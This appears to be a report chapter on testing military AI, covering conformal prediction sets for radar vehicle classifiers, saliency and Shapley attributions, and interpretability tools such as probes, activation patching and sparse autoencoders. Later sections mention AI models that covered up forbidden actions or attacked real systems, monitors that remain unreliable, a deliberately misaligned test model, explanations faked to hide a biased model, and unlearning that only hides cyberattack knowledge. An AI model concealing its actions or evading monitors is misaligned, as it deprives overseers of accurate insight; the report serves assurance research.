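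### Rare vehicle types

Even with perfectly exchangeable images, 90% coverage overall doesn't mean 90% for each vehicle type. Suppose 200 of 10,000 operational images show rocket launchers:

| Type | Images | Sets containing the correct label | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket launcher | 200 | 82 | 41% |
| All other types | 9,800 | 8,918 | 91% |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% |

The guarantee holds even though the sets miss 59% of the launchers. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023) includes a more extreme example, which Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania gave at a workshop on AI in the US Army. With a 95% target, a group that makes up less than 5% of cases might have no coverage at all.

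The usual remedy is a separate cut-off for each type. The program compares the score for the label "rocket launcher" only with the scores of calibration images that show launchers, so coverage is at least 90% for each type. The type of a new vehicle needn't be known in advance, because the program tests every label in turn, but there must be calibration images of every type. The formula for k requires at least nine per type for 90% coverage, though with so few the actual coverage would be very uncertain. Even if 20 of the 999 calibration images show launchers, coverage for launchers could easily be anywhere from 75% to 99%.

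*Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) offers a compromise for datasets with many rare classes. It guarantees the average of the per-class coverage rates, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Coverage can still be poor for one class, since the average is 90% even if nine classes have 95% coverage and the tenth has 45%.

Developers can also group images by region, radar angle or season, provided the program can identify which group a new image belongs to. Radar angle is easy to identify because the aircraft records it. Overlapping groups, such as launchers seen from a steep angle, are harder. Roth described an algorithm that handles them without assuming exchangeability, but it learns from the correct labels of earlier cases, which again may arrive late or not at all.

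Coverage can depend on geography as much as on vehicle type. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) classified satellite images by land use and found sets with more than 90% coverage overall but less than 90% in the worst region. Its own method maintained coverage in every region, with smaller sets than cut-offs from single regions produced. The method required labelled images from each region, and the result doesn't extend to a region with no data. *GeoDose-CP* (2026) predicted ranges of numerical values, instead of labels, around Australian coal mines. With a 90% target at each mine, it found coverage of about 80% at one and 99% at another.

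### Coverage and set sizes in practice

Pourkamali-Anaraki's drone images are a useful test because, like much military data, they are scarce and varied. They show seven kinds of scene, including fires, floods and traffic collisions, with only 386 images for training and 261 for calibration. The experiment compared the simple score with a cumulative one, which adds up the confidence scores from the most likely label down to the correct one. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) provides a harder case, with satellite images from around the world in 62 classes. All the results below are for a 90% target:

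| Data and method | Coverage | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|
| Drone images, simple score | 91% | 1.75 of 7 |
| Drone images, cumulative score | 95% | 2.48 of 7 |
| Satellite images, cut-offs adapted to location | 88.6% | 7.12 of 62 (median) |
| Rescue robot's terrain photographs, ordinary method | 100% | 5 of 5 |
| Rescue robot's terrain photographs, online adjustment | 90.7% | 3.52 of 5 |

The drone results are encouraging for such a small collection, though the calibration and test images came from the same source. Temperature scaling changed coverage very little, and with one of the three networks it made the sets built with the cumulative score about 9% larger. Better-calibrated confidence therefore doesn't always produce smaller sets. In the satellite experiment, coverage was near or above the target in Africa, the Americas and Oceania, but lower in Asia and Europe.

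Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio (2024), in *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, also used the method to build prediction sets for radar targets when only a few measured images were available for training and calibration. Small sets on MSTAR would not be strong evidence that the method is useful, because that collection's targets are easy to classify. Milligan (2026), in *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, found in preliminary tests on the newer 40-type collection that moving a vehicle off-centre or rotating it substantially reduced performance.

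Britain's defence laboratory has tried a related method on object detection, described in *Application of Conformal Prediction to Aerial and Satellite Images* (Copley, Finlay and Hiett, 2024). The researchers had in mind Tyche, a small British military satellite that must process images in orbit because it can send only limited data to the ground. Their method sets a detector's threshold so that the expected share of missed objects stays below a limit. They tried limits of 30–50% on satellite images and 10–30% on drone images. Some real objects received scores close to zero, so a much stricter limit would make the detector report many boxes that contain nothing. The researchers note that missed objects are generally the most serious errors in intelligence work, but that too many false reports frustrate analysts. They plan to include the method in a wider set of assurance tests and suggest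 that it could be one of the checks before a model's release.

### When to hand a case to a person

The simplest rule, which *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes, is to accept the model's answer when the set contains one label and abstain when it contains several or none. Argüello Ron and colleagues recommend this rule for their robots, with a person deciding the unclear cases.

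This rule may reduce errors less than the guarantee suggests. With 90% coverage, the vehicle model would give a single label for roughly 2,840 of its 3,000 test images, and about 136 of those labels would be wrong. Sending the other 160 images to an analyst would reduce the error rate on the rest only from 6% to 4.8%. Here the rule is equivalent to a confidence threshold of 83%, and conformal prediction is only a way to choose that threshold.

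The 90% coverage guarantee applies to all the images together, so single-label answers may be right less than 90% of the time. If half the sets had one label and all the misses were among them, one in five of those answers would be wrong. Testers should measure the error rate of the single-label sets separately.

A better rule depends on what the operator will do with the answer. *Post-Hoc Conformal Prediction for Reliable Wireless Communications* (2026) cites a proof that a cautious decision-maker loses nothing by first finding the prediction set and then choosing the action with the best worst case within it. If the set is "T-72 or T-62" and the response to both tanks is the same, the operator doesn't need to know which it is. If the set is "truck or rocket launcher", the worst case of an attack is killing a truck driver, so the decision should go to an analyst.

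Analysts need time to review each set they receive. If 20% of 3,000 images had several labels that called for different actions, and each image took 30 seconds to resolve, the analyst would need five hours. Raising the coverage target adds to this work because the sets get larger. On the drone images, raising it from 80% to 90% increased the average set from 1.14 labels to 1.75. The ordinary method gives users no direct control over set size, but newer versions let them limit it, for example to two labels, and then estimate how likely the set is to miss the right one. That may suit an operator with little time, if the estimated risk is acceptable.

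Developers can also calibrate an alert on the dangerous cases alone. Researchers at Stanford University and the US Air Force did this for test pilots in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025). They simulated a manoeuvre with varying aircraft characteristics until they had 50 flights that became unsafe, then used those flights to set the alert's threshold. The guarantee therefore limits the share of unsafe flights in which the alert fails to warn the pilot at least a quarter of a second ahead, however rare unsafe flights are. In simulated tests, this share stayed below the chosen limit. The guarantee carries over to a real aircraft only if its characteristics are typical of those simulated.

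The makers of the vehicle model could build a similar alert for rocket launchers. To miss no more than 1% of launchers on average, they would need at least 99 calibration images of launchers. The guarantee would not limit how many trucks set off the alert, so testers would have to measure that separately.

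## Explanations of individual outputs

Confidence scores and prediction sets indicate how far an operator can trust an answer, but they don't explain it. If the vehicle model labels an image "T-72", the label may come from the tank's shape or from the field it is parked in. Explanation methods try to identify the basis for one output at a time. Most calculate attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. A saliency map displays these scores as colours over the image.

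Testers use explanations to find faults, to support a claim that a model will work beyond its test images, and to investigate accidents. Operators use them to decide whether to accept an answer. A method can suit one of these purposes and fail another. A tester looking for faults can use a method that is often wrong, because experiments can check each suspected fault. An assurance case needs a method with measured reliability. An operator has little time and needs help telling right answers from wrong ones, so a saliency map that highlights the tank is of little use if it would look the same for a T-72 and a T-62.

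### Four methods on one radar image

The simplest saliency map uses gradients. For each pixel, a program calculates how fast the score for "T-72" would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. If the score were 3 × turret brightness + 1 × ground brightness, the gradient would be 3 for the turret and 1 for the ground. In a real network, gradients describe only the effect of tiny changes, and they can be close to zero for an important feature if the score has levelled off.

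Integrated gradients, a variant that addresses this problem, starts from a baseline image, usually black, and brightens it in steps until it becomes the real one. It averages each pixel's gradient over the steps and multiplies the result by the pixel's total change in brightness. A black baseline causes trouble with radar images, where a vehicle blocks the beam and leaves a dark shadow that shows its outline. The shadow's pixels are already nearly black, so their attribution is close to zero however much the network relies on them. Grad-CAM, another variant, takes gradients at a late layer of the network, where each number summarises a patch of the image, so its map is coarser.

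LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", needs no access to the model's parameters, which helps when a contractor keeps them secret. A program might divide an image into 50 patches, make 1,000 copies with random patches blanked out, and record the model's confidence for each copy. It then fits a linear formula with one coefficient per patch, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. A coefficient of 0.2 means keeping the patch raises confidence by about 20 percentage points. A second run blanks out different random patches, so it may produce different coefficients.

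SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are parts of the image. Suppose a program shows the model every combination of three regions, replaces the rest with noise, and records the logit for "T-72", measured from its value with no regions shown:

| Regions shown | Score for "T-72" |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Shadow | 1 |
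| Ground | 2 |
| Vehicle | 3 |
| Shadow and ground | 3 |
| Vehicle and shadow | 5 |
| Vehicle and ground | 6 |
| All three | 8 |

The ground adds 2 points on its own or after the shadow, and 3 points once the vehicle is visible. Its average contribution over the six possible orders of adding the regions is (2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 3) / 6, or 2.5. The same calculation gives 4 for the vehicle and 1.5 for the shadow. The three values add up to 8, so the ground accounts for 31% of the score. Fifty patches would have about a thousand trillion combinations, so SHAP software estimates the values from a sample of them.

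A counterfactual example is an altered image that receives a different label. A program could search for the smallest change to an image that switches its label from "T-72" to "T-62". If weakening the echo from the gun is enough to switch the label, the network was relying on the gun. An unrestricted search often finds faint noise that means nothing to a person, so testers usually limit the search to realistic changes, such as different ground under the same vehicle.

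### How a map can expose a shortcut

Researchers have used these methods to find faults in radar classifiers. Shaya describes an experiment in which Heiligers and Huizing applied Grad-CAM to a network with 97.6% accuracy on MSTAR. They found that the network relied on the ground to identify six of the ten vehicle types.

*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* measured this reliance with Shapley values for the vehicle, its shadow and the ground. Across eight networks, the ground's share ranged from 27% to 50%. The network with the largest share was also the most accurate on the test images, at 98.2%. In another network, the vehicle's presence lowered the average score for the correct answer for the four vehicle types that stood out least from the ground.

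The diagnosis also identified a fault that developers could fix. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* retrained six networks to respond less to the ground, and the ground's share of their response fell from 24–44% to 5–9%.

Attribution maps are harder to interpret for radar images than for photographs. *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* (2024) points out that networks use shadows and spots of interference as well as the vehicle itself. A highlighted patch beside the vehicle may therefore be legitimate evidence, and Heiligers and Huizing reported 77% accuracy from shadows alone. Testers need outlines of both the vehicle and its shadow to measure how much of the highlighting falls on the surrounding ground.

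*SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) warns that judging an explanation method by how much of its map falls on the vehicle penalises an accurate map of a model that uses the surroundings. A misleading map can also fall mostly on the vehicle and so score well, which is the more dangerous error in an assurance case.

### Maps that barely depend on the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's parameters with random values, one layer after another, and compared the saliency maps before and after. If a map explains what the network learned, it should change when the learned parameters are replaced.

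When the network's layers were randomised, maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, stayed almost the same even when every layer was random. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but a person could still make out the photographed bird in the new maps.

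In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly assigned labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. The researchers compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without using a trained model.

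*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this result. If a picture contains only one object, a good map and a bad one may both highlight it. The researchers therefore made images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its maps for a trained network looked different from its maps for a random one.

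A typical radar test image also has one bright vehicle in the middle, so a map centred on the vehicle is weak evidence that the method works. Testers could adapt the two-object check by placing two vehicles in each image and training a network to classify only the one on the left.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, people either settled such disagreements with arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

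On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked the patches in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of 0.001 across individual pixels. Comparing pixels instead of patches probably explains some of the lower correlation. The two methods also measure different things, since SmoothGrad estimates sensitivity to small changes, while integrated gradients takes the difference between the model's output for the image and for a baseline and divides it among the pixels. Both could be correct, so testers have to decide what they want to measure before they choose a method.

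*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites work showing that an adversary can make LIME and SHAP produce harmless-looking explanations for a biased model. A buyer should therefore be wary of explanations that come only from the contractor.

### Measuring faithfulness

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model used, whether or not that makes sense to a person. The usual check is the deletion test, which removes patches of the image from most to least important and records the model's confidence at each step. If the attribution is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, giving a small area under the confidence curve. The insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the most important patches first.

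The result depends on what replaces the deleted patches. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven methods on a network that classified breast scans. These are some of their deletion scores, where lower is better:

| Order of removal | Black patches | White patches | Patches hidden inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
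| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

When the removed patches were replaced with black, choosing them with Grad-CAM was hardly better than choosing them at random. The black was darker than anything in the scans, so the network's confidence probably fell sharply because the altered images were unlike real scans, whichever patches were missing. Hiding patches inside the network avoids this problem, and Grad-CAM then had a clear advantage. The network was only 57% accurate and the test set had 116 scans, so the ranking may not hold for other networks or datasets, but the effect of how patches are replaced is hard to dismiss.

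Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found the same instability with more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs, and proved that it affects even a simple linear model. For that model, integrated gradients is among the best possible methods if the test sets deleted pixels to zero, but plain gradients are among the best if it adds random noise to them. The insertion test gave steadier rankings, though 80% of its score came from images very unlike ordinary ones. None of the existing pixel replacements they tried both removed the information and kept the image realistic. Their own replacement, generated separately for each model, balanced these two aims better.

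Retraining the model after each deletion avoids testing it on strange images. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), a well-known benchmark that uses retraining found that many popular methods ranked features no better than chance. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It compared pairs of models and checked whether LIME and SHAP correctly reflected differences in the models' sensitivity. The check failed for about 14% of the applicable pairs, so the methods identified the top features correctly in most cases. This is accurate enough for choosing what to investigate, but it is poor support for a safety claim.

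### What an attribution cannot settle

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more basic limit on SHAP, integrated gradients and any other method with two properties. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output, and a feature that acts independently of the others gets the same attribution as it would on its own.

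These properties cause trouble in a model with a single input, where the attribution must equal the output for the real input minus the output for the baseline. If the input is the brightness of an image patch and the baseline is black, the score for "rocket launcher" might be 0.5 both at the baseline and at the patch's actual brightness. The attribution would then be zero, even though the score might jump to 0.9 if the patch were slightly brighter. A model that does not respond to the patch at all would have the same attribution.

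Bilodeau and colleagues showed that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, these attributions may predict how the output would respond to a change in the input no better than guessing. This is a worst-case result, and it need not hold under stronger assumptions about the model. The researchers recommend testing the specific question directly by running the model many times on altered inputs.

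For the vehicle model, testers could paste the vehicle from each image onto 100 different patches of ground and count how often the label changes. A computer can quickly do the 300,000 runs needed for 3,000 images. This would give a rate with a margin of error, which no saliency map provides. Shaya cites an experiment of this kind in which swapping the ground in test images reduced accuracy to 50–60%. Pasted images lack the radar echoes that bounce between vehicle and ground, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from the editing.

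### Explanations in defence programmes

DARPA ran its Explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the programme's online toolkit. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe the goal as AI systems that end users could understand and appropriately trust. Some explanation techniques also improved accuracy, although DARPA had expected the most accurate models to be the hardest to explain. One technique checked whether a classifier was relying on the same kind of evidence as in training, and raised accuracy on aircraft photographs from 87.5% to 88.9%.

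About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* reports that users preferred systems with explanations, but that explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for people to need help. Explanations were more useful when the AI system was wrong, particularly in unusual cases, but the effort of interpreting them could make users perform worse. About 85% of the participants worked unsupervised, for example through an online crowdsourcing service, so the findings may not apply to trained analysts under pressure.

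In one study, radiologists saw example images chosen to explain how an algorithm diagnosed collapsed lungs. They became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at diagnosing the condition. Predicting the answer could help a tester anticipate failures, but an operator needs to know whether the answer is right. In another project, people with an explanation tool were better than automated systems alone at detecting deliberately corrupted models.

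Dstl, the British defence laboratory, has also treated explanations as a way to find weaknesses in AI systems. *Explainability for Vulnerability Identification in AI systems* (2022) commissioned research on whether explanations could locate inputs that make machine-vision models misbehave, so that engineers could then write rules to keep those inputs from causing harm. Dstl wanted tests on an object detector and an image segmentation model, which labels each part of a scene, using real cameras and at least one commercial robot. It also required controls and null hypotheses, which is sensible because a meaningless map can look convincing. The document sets out the task and its deadlines, so it shows that the ministry was interested but not whether the idea worked.

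The Department of Defense guidebook has a chapter on "visibility", meaning access to information about how a model reaches its decisions. The chapter mainly argues that a model can pass a small set of tests by luck, so testers need evidence that it decides "for the right reasons". It covers saliency maps, Shapley values, LIME and metamorphic testing, which changes an input in a way that should alter the output predictably or not at all. It also calls for documentation of the model and its training data, and suggests keeping diagnostic equipment in fielded systems despite its weight and power demands. For an accident investigation, that equipment would need to store the input image and identify the exact model version.

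Some of the guidebook's measures involve retraining the model without a particular input. This shows whether the model could perform well without that input, but not whether the fielded model uses it.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

Explanations can cause over-reliance, where people accept wrong answers more readily. Krishna and colleagues cite a study in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at detecting and correcting mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* also found that explanations did not improve accuracy. DARPA, however, found that explanations help most when the system is wrong. The difference may depend on whether an explanation reveals the error. A heat map with a hot spot on a field would alert an analyst, while one centred on a misidentified tank would probably reassure them.

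*Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) argues that testers should treat the operator as part of the system. Many programmes assume that a person will catch the machine's errors, but few test this effectively, and programmes often overlook the chance that a person will overrule a correct answer. In the paper's example, a system that is 95% reliable performs worse in practice than one that is 90% reliable, because users struggle to correct the first system's mistakes.

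Suppose analysts correct one in ten of the first system's errors and seven in ten of the second's, and wrongly overrule 1% of correct answers from either. The combined accuracy of analyst and system is then 94.6% with the first system and 96.1% with the second. An explanation is worth including if it raises this combined accuracy, whatever users think of the explanation.

Measuring this is difficult because, as Helmer and colleagues note, most trials can recruit only tens of participants. If 20 analysts work with explanations and 20 without, and their individual accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the margin of error on the difference is about ±5 points. The trial would probably fail to detect a 3-point improvement. Having each analyst work both with and without explanations, on different images, would remove much of this variation.

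### Requiring explanations or relying on measured performance

The case for requiring explanations is that Grad-CAM and Shapley values showed a model relying on the ground, which the standard accuracy test had missed. An armed force that tested only for accuracy could have fielded such a model because it scored well, without knowing about the problem.

The case against requiring explanations is that they are themselves unreliable measurements. They depend on the method and the baseline, and a blanket requirement could produce many attractive saliency maps that nobody has checked. On this view, a system's performance in varied conditions is closer to what a commander needs to know.

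The disagreement is about whether a good explanation predicts success in new conditions better than direct tests do. The radar evidence gives little support for the claim that it does. Shaya's network that saw almost nothing except the vehicle still misclassified most images from new scenes. Relying on the vehicle was therefore not enough, and a saliency map does not show which features of the vehicle a network has learned or how it combines them. Finding that out would require analysing the network's internal computations.

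There is a better case for using explanations to choose tests than to replace them. If a map suggests that the vehicle model uses the ground, testers can change the ground and measure the effect on accuracy. A contract could limit the fall in accuracy to two percentage points. The contractor could then use any explanation method to find and fix the fault, and the buyer would not have to trust the map.

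## Analysis of a model's internal mechanisms

Testers can check only the inputs they have, so a claim about any other input needs some knowledge of how the model produces its outputs. Suppose the makers of the vehicle model could show that it calculates the label from the hull and turret and uses no information about the ground. They could then claim that a T-72 will get the same label in a field that no radar has imaged. Software engineers routinely make claims like this, because a program's output cannot depend on a variable that the program never reads.

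Mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal computations of a model cause its behaviour, could make such claims possible for trained networks. Researchers work with activations, the numbers a network's units calculate between input and output. Attribution methods score the parts of an input, whereas these researchers try to establish what the network does with those parts. Most recent work concerns language models.

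### Finding information inside a network

The simplest tool is a linear probe. Suppose a tester wants to know whether the vehicle model registers the type of ground. The tester runs 2,000 images through the network, half showing gravel and half grass, and saves the activations from one layer. A program then learns a weight w for each activation a, and a constant b, so that this score is positive for gravel and negative for grass:

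score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The result is a gravel detector that needs almost no extra computation, because the network already calculates the activations. The tester checks it on new images, preferably from a different location, because a probe, like a network, can learn shortcuts.

Probes can be very accurate. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters. They trained the probe on 4,046 examples and tested it on 3,850 others from different datasets, some of which included new kinds of "jailbreak", wording that gets a model to ignore its safety training. Given a random harmful request and a random harmless one, the probe scored the harmful one higher about 99.9% of the time.

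Finding information in a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it. The vehicle model's activations might reveal the type of ground even if every later layer ignores it. This doesn't matter if the goal is only to detect the information, but showing that it affects the model's output requires an experiment.

### A small causal experiment

In activation patching, the standard experiment, researchers run the network on one input and save its activations. They then run it on a second input, but overwrite one activation with its saved value. If the output moves towards the first input's output, that activation helps to cause the difference between the two outputs.

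Suppose one layer of a very small vehicle classifier has three units, A, B and C, and the logit for "T-72" minus the logit for "T-62" equals A + 3B. Unit A responds to the shape of the turret. Units B and C both respond to the ground. In the training images, every T-72 stood on gravel and every T-62 on grass.

| Run | A | B | C | Logit difference | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-72 on gravel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | T-72 |
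| T-62 on grass | −1 | −1 | −1 | −4 | T-62 |
| T-62 on grass, A overwritten | 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | T-62 |
| T-62 on grass, B overwritten | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | T-72 |
| T-62 on grass, C overwritten | −1 | −1 | 1 | −4 | T-62 |

Overwriting B changes the label, so the model relies mainly on the ground. Overwriting C does not change it, although a probe would detect gravel from C as easily as from B. The experiment also lets testers predict the model's answer for a T-62 on gravel, which nobody has imaged. A will be −1 and B will be 1, a difference of 2, so the model will wrongly answer "T-72". Testers can check this prediction by imaging a T-62 on gravel.

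In a real network, a layer may have thousands of units, and nobody knows the formula in advance. Changing one unit may have no effect because another does the same job. Patching can also produce combinations of activations that no real image would cause, much as blacking out parts of a scan produces an unrealistic one.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an experiment with a related technique called steering, in which researchers directly raise or lower an internal quantity. The language model Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions it was given. When the researchers added a statement suggesting that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the drop to an interaction between internal signals for harm and refusal, which reduced the weight the network gave to the correct answer. Turning down a single refusal signal raised accuracy to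 93%, recovering 58 of the 67 lost answers.

Anthropic presents this result as preliminary, and it concerns one behaviour in one model, but it is a good example of what causal analysis can offer. Military staff often ask questions that mention harm, and they would struggle to notice a wrong answer given in place of a refusal.

### Splitting a network into readable parts

In the Haiku experiment, researchers could already name the internal signals they changed. Naming such signals is difficult because a single unit can appear to respond to unrelated things. For example, one unit in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere, divides reverse engineering a network into three steps: splitting it into parts,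 describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. The review identifies unsolved problems at every step.

Sparse autoencoders are the best-known method for the splitting step. An autoencoder is a second, smaller network that takes the activations from one layer, typically a few thousand numbers, and converts them into a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero. It then rebuilds the original activations from this list. Training minimises a loss such as:

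loss = squared error of the rebuilt activations + penalty × number of non-zero entries

Each entry in the list is called a feature. To find out what a feature represents, researchers look at the inputs that produce its highest values and propose a description, such as "question marks". They check the description by using it to predict the feature's value on new inputs, or by changing the feature's value and observing the model's output. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) describes sparse autoencoders as an effective way to find interpretable features without labelled data.

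An attribution graph shows how features combine to produce one output. These graphs are hard to build because a feature usually depends on a very large number of units, each of which transforms its input in a non-linear way. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) address this by training a "transcoder" to imitate a layer using only a few active features at a time. Researchers run the model on one input and note which features are active. They then calculate each feature's contribution to later ones, roughly its value multiplied by the strength of the connection, and discard the weak links. The remaining links form a diagram from the input to the output. To check it, researchers suppress a feature in the original model and see whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

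Each graph covers only one input, so a tester would need many graphs to support a general claim. The graphs also describe the transcoders, not the model itself, so any error in how the transcoders imitate the model could hide part of its real computation.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Smith and colleagues built their accurate linear probe mainly as a baseline for sparse autoencoders. They expected a detector based on a few readable features to cope better with new jailbreaks, because it would have less opportunity to learn shortcuts, but it coped worse. Detectors with one feature could not fit even the training examples. Detectors with about 20 features did well on familiar requests but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

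This was partly because the autoencoder discarded relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, its score (on a scale where 1 is perfect) fell by about 0.002 on familiar requests and by 0.04–0.05 on unfamiliar ones. A tester who compared the two probes only on familiar requests would have missed most of the loss.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and Engels, 2025) compared the two approaches across many datasets and reached a similar conclusion. Autoencoder detectors performed better on some datasets but worse on average, including when training examples were scarce or labels unreliable. Adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. Earlier positive results had each come from a single case, and their comparisons varied in rigour. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE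 Probing* reports that promising results kept disappearing once the researchers found a strong simple method to compare with.

The autoencoder did help Google DeepMind's team to find a fault in its data. Only the harmless examples included questions, so one of the features that best separated harmless from harmful requests seemed to represent question marks. This is the same kind of shortcut as the clutter in MSTAR. The team corrected the data before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison may understate the autoencoder's value. But Kantamneni and Engels used simpler tools to find similar faults.

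Results on detecting harmful requests do not rule out other uses of autoencoders. Smith and colleagues still recommend them for exploring unexplained failures, but doubt that they will transform the field. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure progress.

### Translating activations into text

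Autoencoder features and attribution graphs need trained researchers to interpret them, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* acknowledges. The company's newer method describes activations in sentences instead. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the more training reinforces the first copy's description.

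The method has helped to explain real faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had picked up on misleading hints that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. In a separate test, automated investigators had to find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did. Those with access to the descriptions did better than those using other methods, and could succeed without seeing the training data. This could matter to defence buyers, who often cannot see a contractor's data, though they would still need access to the model's activations.

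However, the descriptions can contain false details, such as a king who is never mentioned in the passage about a historical dynasty that the model is reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right, and that claims repeated across neighbouring words were more likely to be true. They also tested whether the descriptions captured what caused the model's output. While Claude was writing a couplet, the description of its activations suggested that the couplet would end with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted the edit back into activations and added the result to the model. The rhyme changed as intended only about half the time.

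Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full explanation of how networks work. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), it now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a full explanation has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has proved workable. Near-term safety work has also become more urgent, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and some have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic already uses monitors based on interpretability tools in its live services, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

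### The AI Forge programme

Armed forces have requirements that commercial laboratories may have little reason to meet. AI Forge is an American research programme that DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the government's standards institute. It offers university teams access to computing and models on the scale that leading AI companies use. The organisers based its research problems partly on a January 2026 workshop with eight of those companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies.

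The programme's guide for researchers, DARPA's *AI Forge*, covers interpretability, control and resistance to attack. It calls for "operational interpretability", meaning methods that personnel can use in real missions to understand a model's reasoning and uncertainty and to anticipate its failures. These methods would have to work at scale, suit different users and produce explanations that someone can verify. With the vehicle model, a developer might need a full causal diagram, while an analyst would need a short warning within seconds that the label depends on the ground. The guide sets five challenges in this area:

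- Researchers should scale up causal methods until they can show which mechanisms produce a decision, how those mechanisms behave under stress and how they change during operation.
- When a system fails after a long series of interactions, investigators should be able to find the cause without access to the model's internals.
- Software should produce explanations automatically for different users and types of data, including sensor data, and check them continuously. Otherwise, fluent but false explanations could lead people to trust the system too much.
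- Operators should be able to trace how an agent forms goals, makes plans, uses tools and updates its memory.
- Evaluators need ways to judge scientific work by AI systems that exceed human expertise.

The challenge on causal methods is the most relevant to an assurance case, because it calls for predictions that testers can check. Natural language autoencoders produce explanations that are easy to read but sometimes wrong, which illustrates the guide's concern about fluent explanations. Unlike DARPA's programme on predicting model performance, the interpretability challenges set no numerical targets, such as a maximum rate of false explanations. Without such targets, it will be hard to say whether a method is good enough for operational use.

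### What would count in an assurance case

Finding a fault is relatively straightforward because testers can check any suspicion by experiment, as they can with saliency maps. An internal analysis can also reveal faults that ordinary tests miss. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models whose developers had tried to remove knowledge useful for cyberattacks. The models scored lower on questions about it, but most of the removal methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than delete it.

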